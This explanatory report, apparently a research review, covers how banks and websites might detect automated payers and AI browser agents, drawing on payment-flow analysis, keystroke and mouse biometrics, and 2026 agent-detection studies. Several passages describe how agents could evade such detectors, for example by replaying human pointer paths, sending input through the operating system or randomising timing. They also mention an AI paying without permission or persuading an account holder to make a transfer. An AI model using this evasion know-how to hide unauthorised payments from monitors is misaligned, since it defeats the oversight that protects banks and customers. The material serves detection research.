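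These results are informative because Ling and colleagues formed the groups without looking at the time of day. But the results are still far from what a bank would need. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 would mean catching about 19% of machines at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.78 would mean catching about 11%. The real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so these figures are only rough guides.

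Part of the overlap comes from operators with a strong daily rhythm. Of the payers in linked clusters, 7.4% had an amplitude above 1.5, which corresponds to fitting all activity into less than about ten hours a day. The census suggests that real demand from people may drive some of this traffic, though a script that runs once a day would also have a high amplitude.

More importantly, the test did not compare machines with people. Many of the payers for advertised services are presumably also software, and their daily rhythm may come from the people who give them work. The 0.79 therefore shows that an automated payer can keep human-looking hours because its owner sleeps, without any attempt at mimicry.

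### Why common rules of thumb failed

In the x402 data, only about 2% of the payers in linked clusters or making fictitious payments were active on just one day, compared with 72.6% of payers across the whole network. The popular rule that a wallet used once and abandoned probably belongs to a bot would therefore have flagged nearly three quarters of all payers while missing about 98% of the operators' wallets. Operators who have set up and funded a fleet of wallets tend to keep using it, whereas many ordinary users try a service briefly and leave.

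Regularity was not much better as a sign of fake activity. Investigators of fake trading usually look for identical amounts, steady timing, and groups of accounts funded from one source. A legitimate AI agent can show all of these. If it pays $0.001 each time it looks up a price, its payments will be identical and frequent. If a company manages agents for thousands of customers, it may well fund all their wallets from one account.

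Ling and colleagues think that perfectly even intervals between transactions over a long period are still some evidence, because real demand usually varies. They don't treat this pattern as proof, since an honest agent can also run on a schedule.

### Following the money instead

The census bases its verdict on *value closure*, meaning whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. The researchers traced the x402 payments, the money that first funded each wallet, and the money that recipients later passed on. They linked wallets that shared a dedicated funder or had an improbable pattern in their addresses. They did not link wallets merely because the same exchange had funded them, since exchanges send money to many unrelated customers.

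In the simplest case, three wallets made 27.1 million payments almost entirely to themselves in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Four other clusters moved $779,489 in a loop, and none of it reached an outsider. Human-like pauses between the payments would not have changed either finding.

The largest internal cluster had 337 wallets, each starting with $40 or $50. They made 31.6 million payments to one hub, which received $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the original funder. Because the rest went elsewhere, the census did not call these payments fictitious. It also makes no claim about the operator's intent. A platform could use such payments for its internal accounts while serving real customers whose dealings would not appear on the blockchain.

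Clusters that rest on shared funding alone are less certain than the others. If each of them is really a set of independent users, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85.0% to 72.4%. The value of genuine trade is much less clear. It could be as high as $20.3 million, but only $187,861 demonstrably went from unlinked payers to services in the public catalogue.

Value closure is a good test for fake demand because it doesn't depend on how human the payer looks. For the same reason, it can't separate machines from people. An AI that bought computing power without permission would be paying an outside party, so its payments would pass the test. The test also requires data on the whole chain of transfers, which a single bank rarely has.

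For the 15% of payments outside any cluster, Ling and colleagues went back to human judgement. Seven annotators labelled 500 payers as "organic", "non-organic" or ambiguous, based on summaries of their behaviour. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by a multi-annotator kappa, was 0.65. The researchers dropped 62 payers whose majority label was ambiguous, then trained three models on nine features, such as the number of payments and active days. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was between 79% and 83%. Leaving out the hardest cases probably raised these figures.

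At least two of the three models flagged 87.8% of the 457,400 remaining payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. The confidence interval is 0.2 percentage points wide, but it covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the labels. The researchers warn that the annotators may have had a stereotype of what fake traffic looks like, which the models would then have learned. The models' agreement offers little reassurance because all three learned from the same labels. For these reasons, the researchers left the estimate out of the census's main results.

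### What card companies report

Card networks and payment processors have far more data than these researchers, but the figures they publish are harder to interpret. For example, Stripe announced in May 2025 that a new model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives the rates as 59% before and 97% after.

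Card testing is hard to detect at large businesses. Emily Sands, who leads Stripe's work on data and machine learning, told McKenzie in *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe* that attackers hide their attempts among a big merchant's many payments, where a sudden spike might just be a flash sale, and that they keep changing their methods. Stripe therefore estimates how common card testing is overall and which businesses and card issuers are under attack, and adjusts its threshold for blocking payments. It may block a payment during an attack that it would allow on a quiet day.

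Stripe's 97% detection rate for attacks is not directly comparable with the 83% accuracy in labelling Ethereum addresses, because the two figures measure different things. Stripe's model looks for coordinated attacks and uses the recent history of the buyer, card, device and merchant, as well as the times and amounts of payments. The detection rate also depends on the total number of attacks, which Stripe has to work out itself, so an attack that nobody ever noticed would not lower the rate.

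The announcement gives no false positive rate for the new model, so readers can't tell how many legitimate payments it blocks to reach 97%. Stripe does track this. When it upgraded its defences during the 2022 wave, it said it had halved the number of successful attacks without blocking a larger share of legitimate payments.

In 2024 Visa said that its score for enumeration, the automated guessing of card details, had an 85% lower false positive rate than other risk models. Without a baseline, that could mean 1.5% instead of 10%, or 0.15% instead of 1%, and only 0.15% would be much use for blocking payments automatically. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) counts hundreds of millions of suspected enumeration transactions in six months, 22% more than in the previous six. Because these are suspected cases, the count depends on what Visa's detectors recognise.

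Attackers now spread their tests thinly across merchants worldwide, according to Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025), so simple limits on the number of attempts catch less than they once did. Some scripts are still easy to detect because they are carelessly written. McKenzie, who used to sell software online, recalls an attack in which every email address had the same pattern followed by six random digits at hotmail.com. He had sold about 8,000 copies to genuine customers, none of whom had such an address, so a one-line rule could identify the fakes.

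### Ordinary bank accounts

None of these tests used ordinary bank accounts. Banks can't publish their customers' payments, and even a bank's own analysts would have trouble labeling payments as human or automated, because a statement shows that an account paid a bill but not whether a person or a program gave the instruction. A bank could label some payments using other information, such as by treating those confirmed with a fingerprint as human and standing orders as automated. That would leave out the cases that matter most here, in which software operates an account as if it were the customer.

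The blockchain results on the hour of the day should carry over to banks, provided that the bank records when the customer gave the instruction. The gas price has no equivalent, because bank customers don't bid for faster processing. If an account made fifty payments at random times around the clock, the chance of an amplitude above 0.8, the level of a normal waking day, would be only about 3 in 10,000. In principle, a month or two of payments from an active account could therefore reveal software that runs all night, though bursts of payments would make the evidence weaker than that figure suggests.

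The bank would first have to exclude subscriptions, standing orders and other payments whose timing the customer doesn't choose. If a company charges all its subscribers at 3 a.m., for example, their records will show transactions at that hour even if they were asleep.

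## Can typing and mouse movement show that no person is present?

A session on a bank's website or app might show whether software is operating an account when payment records can't. Behavioural biometrics tries to do this by measuring small physical details of how the account is used, many of which last only a fraction of a second.

### What the sensors record

A keyboard reports when each key goes down and when it comes up. Software uses these times to calculate the *hold time*, how long a key stays down, and the *flight time*, the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. In an example from *Keystroke Dynamics*, the web page for a data set Killourhy and Maxion published in 2009, a typist held the full stop for 149 milliseconds and pressed the T key 398 milliseconds after pressing the full stop. The flight time was therefore 398 − 149 = 249 milliseconds.

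Flight times can be negative because fast typists often press the next key before they release the last one. If someone holds a key for 110 milliseconds and presses the next after 80, the flight time is −30 milliseconds. A simple script that presses and releases one key at a time never produces such an overlap. Scripts don't normally make typing mistakes, so corrections can suggest a person. But corrections are weak evidence on their own, since people and two of the AI agents in *FP-Agent* (2026) used the backspace and delete keys at similar rates.

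The browser reports the cursor's position many times a second, which is enough to work out its speed and path. Dividing the straight-line distance by the distance travelled gives a simple measure of how direct the path was. If a button is 400 pixels away and the cursor travels 460 pixels to reach it, the result is 0.87. People tend to speed up, slow down near the target and pause briefly before they click. A crude script makes the cursor jump to the button or move there in a perfectly straight line at constant speed.

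Phones also provide data on touch and motion. BioCatch (2022) says that it analyses how hard someone presses the screen, how they scroll and how they hold the phone. A phone in someone's hand always moves slightly, but stillness is weak evidence of a machine because plenty of people bank with their phone flat on a table.

### A human, or the account holder?

These measurements can help determine whether a human is operating the device and whether that human is the account holder. Vendors often merge these two questions. BioCatch, for example, promises in a single sentence to detect both impostors and automated attacks.

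A human check compares the session with sessions from many other people and from known software. It needs no earlier data about the customer, so it works even when someone is opening their first account.

An identity check needs *enrolment*. The system records the customer's typing several times and stores a profile, such as the average of each hold and flight time and how much it usually varies. It then compares each new login with the profile. One simple score is the scaled Manhattan distance:

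D = Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ| / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is a new measurement, mᵢ is the customer's average and sᵢ is the usual variation. Suppose a customer normally holds a key for 100 milliseconds, give or take 10, and has a flight time of 150 milliseconds, give or take 30. Someone logs in with a hold time of 110 and a flight time of 240. The score is 10/10 + 90/30 = 4. If the threshold is 3, the system rejects the login or asks for more proof. A real password gives many more measurements.

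The identity check should be harder for a machine to pass than the human check. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) point out in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* that any timing that looks human is good enough when there is no personal profile to match. A program that perfectly reproduced the typing of a randomly chosen stranger would pass every human check based on typing, but it would have only a 1% chance of passing an identity check that wrongly accepted 1% of strangers.

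Failing an identity check doesn't show that a machine is present, because a husband who logs in to his wife's account should fail it too. And an AI that opened the account itself would pass the check at every login, because the stored profile would describe the AI's own typing.

### How well identity checks work

Killourhy and Maxion had 51 people each type the same password, .tie5Roanl, 400 times over eight sessions. For each person, they trained 14 detectors on the first 200 attempts. The detectors then had to distinguish that person's other 200 attempts from five attempts by each of the 50 other people. The usual measure for such tests is the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects the same share of genuine attempts as it accepts from impostors.

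The scaled Manhattan distance did best, with an average equal error rate of 9.6%. The worst detector was a neural network with 83%, which is far worse than guessing. Even the 9.6% may be too low, because the impostors were typing the password for the first few times while the genuine user had already typed it 200 times. Some of the difference between them may have come from practice. Few bank customers would be willing to type a password 200 times to enrol.

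A later competition, *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), used much less typing from each person. More than 185,000 people each copied out 15 sentences, five for enrolment and ten for testing. The final evaluation covered 15,000 people on desktop keyboards and 5,000 on phones, none of whom were in the official training data.

The best system had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktops and 3.61% on phones. That is a big improvement, but at a bank with a million genuine logins a day, a 3.33% error rate would mean wrongly rejecting about 33,000 of them. Stricter thresholds reject even more. When the best desktop system was set to accept only 1% of impostors, it rejected 12% of genuine attempts, and at 0.1% it rejected 44%.

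Using a separate threshold for each person cut the desktop error to 0.77%. However, the organisers calculated each person's ideal threshold from the test scores. A bank has to set the threshold before it knows who is logging in, so it should expect a smaller improvement.

There is less research on mouse movement as an identity check. *Performance evaluation of anomaly detection algorithms for mouse* compared 17 detectors on 58 people. Using about six seconds of data, the best six had equal error rates between 8.8% and 11.6%.

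### People change

The people in the 2024 competition typed all their sentences in one sitting on one device, but bank customers come back weeks later, sometimes with a new phone.

Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, measured how accuracy changes over several weeks. Their 85 participants typed 40 passwords of roughly six to twelve characters, four times each, in weekly sessions over eight weeks. When the profile and the login came from the same week, the four detectors had equal error rates between 14.6% and 27.2%. When they were seven weeks apart, the rates were between 25.5% and 37.1%. On average, the chance of a wrong decision rose by 1.7 percentage points a week.

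These results are much worse than the competition's even without a delay. One reason is that a short password gives less evidence than a sentence. Another is that Parkinson and colleagues trained their neural networks on only about 51 people at a time. But the scaled Manhattan distance needs no such training, and its error rate was 21.0%, more than twice what Killourhy and Maxion found, so an error rate from one test clearly doesn't predict the next one well. Parkinson and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in passwords and test design, though they couldn't tell which mattered most.

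A bank can enrol customers again or keep updating their profiles, but a system that learns from every session it accepts will also learn from any impostor it accepts.

The effect of a new device depends on how different it is from the old one. During the eight weeks, a COVID-19 lockdown forced participants to switch from university computers to their own, which raised the chance of an error by only about half a percentage point. In *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication*, Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2026) studied a bigger change, from phone to tablet, with 114 people. Their system uses a small amount of typing on the tablet to learn how a person's rhythm differs between the two devices, then converts the person's phone data into artificial tablet data to fill out the new profile. Its equal error rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.7% and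 35.0% for two earlier methods. Each decision used 150 keystrokes, far more than a login normally involves.

None of these studies tested injuries, but a hand in plaster would presumably change someone's typing more than a new keyboard does. The effect of age is less clear. On desktops, the best system in the 2024 competition was least accurate for women aged 45 to 79 (94.4%), but on phones it was most accurate for men in the same age group (97.4%).

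### How well human checks work

A check for whether a person is present doesn't depend on the customer's habits staying the same, but it is difficult because it has to detect software that may be new to it.

The simplest tests measure how regular the typing is. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) describes a test that asks an easy question, then measures how long the visitor takes to type the answer and how much the gaps between keys vary. Short answers can provide very little evidence. One sample question asks for the capital of France, and "Paris" has only four gaps. Another asks for 3 plus 5, and typing "8" takes one key press, so there are no gaps to measure.

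Mouse movements carry more information. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) tested their detector, BeCAPTCHA-Mouse, on 15,000 cursor paths, including real ones from 58 people and artificial ones of varying realism. It recognised highly realistic artificial paths from a single movement with an average accuracy of 93%. That is impressive for so little data, but it only shows that the detector could recognise the kinds of artificial path in the test.

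DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2023) found in *BeCAPTCHA-Type* that detectors spotted synthetic keystrokes very accurately with many labelled examples but did poorly with few. A bank would have few examples whenever a new kind of software appeared.

Lotto and colleagues studied how to distinguish human typing from machine typing. Their concern was malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards, but the same question arises in a banking session. They began with 18,816 typing sessions by people and made artificial copies with the same keys but different timing, so that the text couldn't be used to identify the machine. They generated the timing with methods ranging from independent random delays to neural networks trained on human typing. The detectors were given only hold and flight times.

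When a detector was tested on the same method of faking typing that it was trained on, 70 keystrokes were always enough for an AUC above 0.9. The same detectors often did much worse against other methods, because they had learned to recognise the quirks of one program rather than what makes typing human.

Training on a mixture of four methods helped, giving a detector with an AUC above 0.9 for most methods. Its AUC was only about 0.71 for two fairly simple methods, even though one of them was in the training mixture. If the scores for people and machines followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 would catch about 30% of machines at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.71 would catch about 6%. The neural networks were not the hardest to detect, so a more sophisticated method doesn't necessarily imitate people better.

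These figures may not apply to a bank. Lotto and colleagues generated the artificial timing on a computer without sending it through a real keyboard connection, which could add traces of its own or hide some. They also divided the data by session, not by person, so the same typist may have appeared in both training and testing.

### What banks do with the results

Given these error rates, it makes sense for a bank to use behaviour as one signal among several, so that a mismatch can trigger another check instead of locking the customer out. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this kind. At login, the system checks the rhythm in which the user types the password, with an equal error rate of 3.77%. It then keeps monitoring how the user types, and if the typing starts to look suspicious,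 the user must repeat the password check.

BioCatch sells continuous monitoring to banks, mainly to catch fraudulent account openings, account takeovers, scams and the "mule" accounts that criminals use to move money. Its scam detector looks for unusually long sessions and for typing that stops and starts, as when a customer enters account numbers that a scammer is reading out. Checking that the user is human, or is the account holder, would not catch such a scam, because the real customer is typing.

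BioCatch's performance figures are its own claims. It says that a large Latin American bank detected 50% of fraud with transaction monitoring alone and more than 90% after adding behavioural biometrics, with 66% fewer false positives. BioCatch doesn't name the bank or give the initial number of false positives, and the figures are about fraud in general. It also says that more than 99.9% of the applicants it approved for a US card issuer were genuine. This is less impressive than it sounds, because approving everybody would already achieve 99.5% if one applicant in 200 were a fraudster.

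European regulators accept behaviour as proof of identity in some circumstances. EU rules require two of three kinds of proof for many online payments: something the customer knows, something they have or something they are. In a 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority included typing and swiping patterns in the last category, along with the angle at which the customer holds the device. A check that shows only that a human is present could not qualify, because it doesn't show who that human is.

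Privacy law also treats the two checks differently. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data about someone's behaviour are biometric data if they allow or confirm that person's unique identification, and stricter rules apply when they are used for that purpose. A bank that stores a typing profile for each customer is therefore more likely to face those rules than one that only looks for signs of software, though both would be handling personal data.

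### Customers who look automated

BioCatch says that genuine customers type their usernames and passwords, while criminals are more likely to copy and paste them. This rule isn't reliable, because a password manager fills in both fields without any keystrokes. Careful customers also paste long account numbers to avoid mistakes.

Assistive technology causes similar problems. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once. Blind customers who use a screen reader often navigate with the keyboard and may never touch the mouse. Someone who controls the cursor with their eyes or head won't move it the way most people do. A detector trained on typical users could mistake any of these customers for a machine.

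An average false positive rate can hide how a detector affects customers who use assistive tools. Suppose 1% of customers use these tools, and a detector flags every one of them but nobody else. Its false positive rate is only 1%, but those customers have trouble every time they log in. Lotto and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover every accessibility tool and that they can't say how many false alarms their detectors would cause in practice.

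### A person at the keyboard, a machine in charge

Human movements also don't prove that a human made the decisions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot for an online study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some answers had obviously come from a language model, but copying alone couldn't show which ones.

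For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added several bot checks. One was reCAPTCHA v3, a Google tool that scores visitors on their behaviour and past activity. Another was an instruction in white text that people couldn't see but software could read. Sixteen participants used the keyword from the hidden text, but only two of them had low reCAPTCHA scores. A few other participants passed every check with perfect scores but gave identical nonsensical answers.

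One possible explanation is that real people were clicking through the study while an AI wrote their answers. Similarly, if an AI persuaded or paid a bank's account holder to make a transfer, the key hold times, cursor path and phone movements would be genuine and would match their profile.

If an AI pays through an application programming interface, there is no typing or mouse movement to check. This isn't suspicious, because businesses' own software pays the same way.

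## Do current AI agents give themselves away?

In 2026, several research groups measured the signals that AI agents leave during website sessions. The agents they tested were mostly easy to recognise, usually because of the software that carried out their clicks and keystrokes, which a simple bot can also use.

### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* compared AI agents with people on a website built for the study, where the tasks were booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. The agents were OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions. Every visitor had a private copy of the site, so the researchers knew who or what was behind each session, whereas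 researchers studying blockchain addresses can only guess.

The site recorded 418 features of the browser and device, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 features of behaviour. A program then had to decide whether each session came from a person or from one of the seven agents, and if so which one. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's identifications that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases it finds):

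F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the program attributes 100 sessions to Skyvern and is right about 90 of them, but Skyvern made 120 in total. Precision is 90/100, or 0.9, recall is 90/120, or 0.75, and F1 is 0.82, where 1 is a perfect score.

The average F1 was 0.82 with browser features, 0.999 with behavioural features and 1.000 with both. Most of the errors with browser features came from mistaking one agent for another. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome ran on the same laboratory computers and looked identical on these features. No student's browser matched an agent's, but the researchers warn that this is because the students used their own computers. If a customer ran Claude for Chrome on their usual laptop, the bank would presumably see much the same browser data as always.

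The program's F1 levelled off after about one minute of activity when it used both kinds of feature, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Most of the agents had finished the task by the three-minute point.

The researchers also turned on the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic. It stopped one of the seven agents, Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of known bots, so it probably recognised the agent because Manus identifies itself. Cloudflare has since added a system that watches pointer movement, keyboard activity and changes of focus throughout a visit. *Introducing Precursor* gives the example of checking that keys are pressed only when a text field is active. Because the test used an older, free service, it provides little evidence about how well the products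 a bank can buy today would detect agents.

### Pasted text and jumping pointers

A person who types 120 words a minute presses a key about every 100 milliseconds. Of the seven agents, several did not type at all, and the rest typed much faster than that.

| Agent | How it entered text | Average gap between keys |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted it with a keyboard shortcut | None |
| Atlas | Pasted it | None |
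| Comet | Pasted it | None |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled the field directly, but typed when told to | Under 1 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms |
| Skyvern | Typed up to 20 characters and filled in the rest directly | 9.5 ms |

The students' gaps were much longer and varied far more. Pasting is weaker evidence than fast typing, because customers paste too. But ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac and still pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut, which is a mistake few people would make.

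A website's measurements can differ from what the agent's programmers intended. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys, more than three times the gap the site recorded. The researchers think the browser held keystrokes in a queue and then processed several at once. If so, the same agent could have a different typing rhythm on a slower computer.

Every agent moved the pointer to each target in a single jump and clicked immediately, while the students' pointers left continuous trails across the page. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Most scrolled less than the students, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer, so a rule that treats long scrolling as human would have missed it.

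The near-perfect scores depended on testing the program on the tasks it was trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score based on behaviour fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, because the program had partly learned how each agent handled a particular form. Adding browser features raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97.

That recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because the agents ran on only a few machines. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that browser features separated agents from people with an AUC of 0.98 when the test included devices seen in training. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they left whole devices out of training, because much of what the browser features captured was the identity of the researchers' computers.

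### When a detector knows only humans and bots

Many detectors in use today were trained on data from people and scripted bots, before AI agents were common. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such a detector handles an agent. They trained four types of model to label sessions as "human" or "bot", then gave the models 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used browser automation program.

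A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A transformer, which is a more elaborate neural network, did so for 34.5%, and a random forest for 30.0%. The fourth model, XGBoost, which uses decision trees like the random forest, classified none as human. The transformer gave agents an average 63% probability of being bots, so its estimates were often close to 50%.

When the researchers added "agent" as a third label and trained new models on examples, the models identified every agent in all 30 runs. Each run tested the model on about 154 agent sessions it had not seen. Even with no misses, a sample of that size is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.4%.

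Choudhary and colleagues describe the original failure as structural, because two labels can't represent three kinds of visitor. But adding examples of agents to the training data probably mattered more than adding a third label. The researchers acknowledge that a two-label model would also catch agents if its training data included some marked as bots, and XGBoost caught them all without any examples. The third label is still useful because it lets a website treat a customer's shopping agent differently from a card-testing script.

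The two-label experiment may be the better guide to an AI acting without permission, because a bank is unlikely to have recorded sessions from that particular system to train its detector on. Depending on the model, the detector could miss none of the AI's sessions or more than a third of them.

### Why replayed human movements did not help

Choudhary and colleagues also tested whether more realistic pointer movements would help an agent evade the three-label detector. In the hardest test, the agent's pointer followed paths recorded from real people, and the detector still caught all 524 sessions.

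It did so because of an *automation artefact*, a trace left by the software that delivers clicks and keystrokes, no matter what chooses them. When someone moves a mouse by hand, the browser receives a dense stream of position reports leading up to the click. Turning the scroll wheel also produces reports, and the time people hold the button down varies slightly from click to click. Playwright sends the browser commands instead, so much of this detail is missing or too regular, and moving the pointer along a human-like path did not restore it.

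The detector was therefore recognising Playwright. A short script with no language model would leave the same artefact if it ran through Playwright.

The researchers started with 17 measurements of behaviour and removed them one at a time. With only two left (how often the mouse reported a movement and how much click durations varied), a detector still caught every agent and mistook no person or bot for one. When the detector used only the straightness of the pointer's path, it labelled every visitor an agent, so two thirds of its flags were wrong.

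The people and the agents did different tasks, which weakens the comparison between them. The human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and these required constant mouse use. The agents filled in forms, read Wikipedia and logged in to websites. A person reading an article may barely touch the mouse, so the tasks could explain part of the difference in mouse activity. The researchers checked for this by removing measurements related to typing and scrolling, and detection stayed at 100%. But they kept the rate of mouse movement, the measurement that the difference in tasks was most likely to affect.

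The artefact is probably real, since the students and agents in *FP-Agent* did the same tasks and differed in the same way. But Choudhary and colleagues simulated their bots from assumed averages and spreads, so their study is weak evidence of how well a detector tells real bots from people.

### Which product, and which model?

It is easier to recognise that a visitor is software than to work out which software it is. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?*. Three of them, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, used the same OpenAI model. The other three were OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own agents, each using its maker's model. Each agent made 30 visits to a site with seven test pages. Thirty people and three traditional crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically, also visited the site.

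The researchers tried to identify visitors from four kinds of evidence. One was how a visitor's browser set up its encrypted connection, since browsers differ in the encryption methods they offer. Another was the headers sent with each request, which include the browser's name and preferred language.

| Evidence | Sessions identified correctly | F1 for people | F1 for Google's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
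| Timing of page requests | 86% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Encryption settings | 77% | 0.97 | 0 |
| Request headers | 82% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nearly identical encryption settings and headers, and the program never correctly identified Google's from either. Their behaviour on the page separated them completely. (The crawlers are missing from the last row because they didn't run the script that recorded behaviour.)

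Some of these figures make the method look better than it is. To protect the volunteers' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them all use the same team laptop, so a program could identify people just by recognising the laptop. When the researchers removed features that might reveal the device, the F1 score for identifying people from encryption settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The test pages were also designed to bring out differences between agents. For example, the behavioural data included which pages a visitor opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page on every visit. An ordinary banking website would provide fewer such clues.

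Fayolle (2026) reports in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that network, request and browser data together distinguished every agent tested from people and from the other agents. The browser data may explain why this worked better than the network evidence in Kang and colleagues' study. Yet some of the same agents got past every anti-bot tool in the test, so an agent that can be identified from this data may still go undetected in practice.

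The language model behind an agent is harder to identify than the product. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through the same *harness*, the program that shows a model the page and carries out its decisions. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A classifier identified the model from its actions and their timing, with an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task. Guessing would have scored about 0.07.

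The classifier worked only in harnesses and on sites like those it had been trained on. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on one harness scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on another, when guessing would have scored about 0.17. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. When a classifier trained on Wikipedia was tested on Amazon, or the reverse, the F1 for all 14 models fell to between 0.26 and 0.30. So the classifier had learned how a model behaves in a certain harness on a certain site, not a signature that stays the same everywhere.

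It also needed a fairly long record. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, such as clicks and key presses, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. A simple bank transfer might involve far fewer than 100 events.

More capable models were not noticeably harder to identify. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and the classifier's F1 score was only 0.14, with more accurate models slightly easier to identify. Two models ran against this trend. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly and had an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating computers, answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90. With so few models, the study can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

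A product's fingerprint can also go out of date quickly. In *FP-Agent*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent pasted text and its pointer jumped between targets. When Kang and colleagues tested a ChatGPT agent with a newer model, it typed one character at a time and moved the pointer from one target to the next instead of jumping. A bank that had stored the earlier pattern would have needed a new one.

### Pause, think, act

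Choudhary and colleagues had expected the timing of agents' actions to give them away. A language model takes time to read a page and decide what to do, and the software then carries out the decision quickly. This should produce bursts of actions less than a second apart, with pauses of more than a second between bursts while the model works. People tend to act more continuously, and simple scripts tend to act at a steadier pace.

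The researchers designed four measurements to capture this rhythm: how much the gaps between actions varied, whether the gaps fell into a short group and a long group, what share of actions came in bursts, and how long the visitor waited before the first action. When they removed all four, they still detected every agent.

The rhythm may still be present. The automation artefact was clear enough for the detector to work without other information, and the study did not test how well the four measurements would work alone. Other evidence suggests that agents do have a distinctive rhythm. The ChatGPT agent in Kang and colleagues' study acted in rapid bursts separated by long waits. Timing was also the most useful information for telling Lugoloobi and colleagues' 14 models apart, especially the variation in the gaps between actions and the delay before the first action.

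It is much less certain whether tempo can separate agents from people. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested no people, because they assumed that the website already knew its visitor was an agent. In Kang and colleagues' study, request timing identified people worst of all the groups, with an F1 of 0.54. People differ a lot in how long they look at a page, so some will have waits like an agent's.

A timing pattern caused by the model's thinking time should also change as models get faster. It could nearly disappear if an agent planned several steps in advance.

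### Volunteers, default settings and nobody hiding

All these results depend on small groups of people. Nilforushan and colleagues report that AgentShield, another detector, flagged all 139 sessions by agents with default settings and none of the 11 human sessions. But six of AgentShield's authors provided those 11 sessions, and a detector that wrongly flagged 24% of human sessions would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 11.

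*FP-Agent* has better data. Its test set held about 109 human sessions, and the program misclassified none of them when it used both kinds of feature. By the same reasoning, its false positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%. Even that calculation assumes the sessions were independent, but each student made several visits. The students were also all undergraduates at one university, who are likely to use computers more similarly than a bank's customers do. None of the studies measured how often a detector would flag people who use screen readers or dictation software.

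The agents were well-known products or models, mostly with default settings. Their makers wanted them to finish tasks quickly and had little reason to give them human typing speeds. *FP-Agent* notes that none of its seven agents seemed to be trying to avoid detection. Kang and colleagues discuss an opponent who tries to look human, but leave testing this to future work. High detection rates for such agents are good evidence that agents used by honest customers can be detected, but much weaker evidence that a system with a reason to hide would be.

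### Agents that don't use the standard tools

Choudhary and colleagues limited their claims to agents that control a browser through automation software. They expect that an agent whose clicks reach the browser by another route, such as the computer's operating system, would probably escape their detector. Some commercial agents already operate a whole computer this way to use programs other than a browser, so using such a route isn't necessarily a sign of bad intent.

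Finding an automation artefact therefore tells a bank much more than finding none. An artefact makes it fairly certain that software is delivering the clicks, but doesn't show whether the customer approved. Without one, the visitor could be a person or an agent with different tools. Nilforushan and colleagues built an agent for testing defences. It passed the released detectors they tried, although the time between its actions still differed from people's. Whether better imitation could remove that difference too is a separate question.

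An agent that pays through a bank's programming interface or signs cryptocurrency transactions directly avoids these tests altogether.

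## Could randomised behaviour become indistinguishable from a person's?

The AI agents in the 2026 tests were not trying to hide, so the results don't show what would happen if a machine carefully imitated people. Simple random delays don't reproduce human timing, because people act in bursts and then sleep. But a computer can draw its delays, amounts and keystrokes from any probability distribution it is given, including one that describes people accurately. Statistics gives an exact answer to part of the question of whether a detector could still tell such a machine from a person.

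### A limit on every test

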